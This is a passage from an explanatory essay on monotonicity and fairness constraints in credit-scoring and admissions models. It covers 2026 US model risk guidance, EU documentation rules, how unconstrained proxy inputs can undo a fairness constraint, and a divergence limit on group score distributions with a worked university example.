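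The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance in April 2026 and applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying that the new guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards". The new guidance therefore can't require a bank to use a monotone model, though a bank may still find monotonicity a convenient way to show that its model makes sense.

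In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of significant automated decisions about them. The AI Act classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires technical documentation that covers their main design choices and the reasons for them. Neither law mentions monotonicity, but a lender that constrains its model would presumably have to document the direction of each constraint and explain the choice.

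### Can free inputs undo the constraint?

Unconstrained inputs can undo a fairness constraint, just as the inhaler prescription undid the constraint on asthma. The Adult data also record whether a married person is a husband or a wife. If the constraint is that being a woman may never lower the prediction, a model can satisfy it by giving the gender input no effect, and still produce lower predictions for wives than for husbands. Most married women would then be no better off.

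The classroom funding results are consistent with this. With two inputs, the constraints cut the largest equal-opportunity gap by 95%, but with 28 inputs they cut it by only 17%. Wang and Gupta attribute the difference to the extra inputs, which make the groups easier to tell apart and so weaken the limits on the gap. They accept that the method works fully only if developers identify and constrain every relevant input. This is hard to do because many proxies have no natural direction for a constraint.

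Wang and Gupta also remark that correlated inputs cause trouble for statistical measures of fairness. This is true, but a measure of group outcomes at least includes the effect of every proxy, whether or not anyone has identified it. The best reply to the objection is therefore to use both kinds of rule, as Cole and Williamson do with their penalty on group differences. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* combines sign constraints with a limit on

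$$\sum_k \big(P_0(k) - P_1(k)\big)\,\log\frac{P_0(k)}{P_1(k)},$$

where $P_0(k)$ and $P_1(k)$ are the shares of two groups whose scores fall in band $k$. The sum is zero if both groups have the same distribution of scores, and it grows as the distributions move apart. For the university, with one band for acceptance and one for rejection, it is 1.66. The limit restricts effects that pass through proxies, while the monotonicity constraint stops the model from meeting the limit by penalising better results. The limit has to be checked again whenever the applicants change, but the monotonicity guarantee doesn't depend on who applies.

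Using both rules can reduce how much good attributes count. Suppose the university may no longer consider the type of school, and accepts applicants with marks of 80 and 60 with probabilities $p_{80}$ and $p_{60}$. The gap between the two groups' acceptance rates is then $0.6\,(p_{80} - p_{60})$. To keep this gap within ten percentage points, the university could make an applicant with a mark of 80 at most about 17 points more likely to be accepted than one with a mark of 60.
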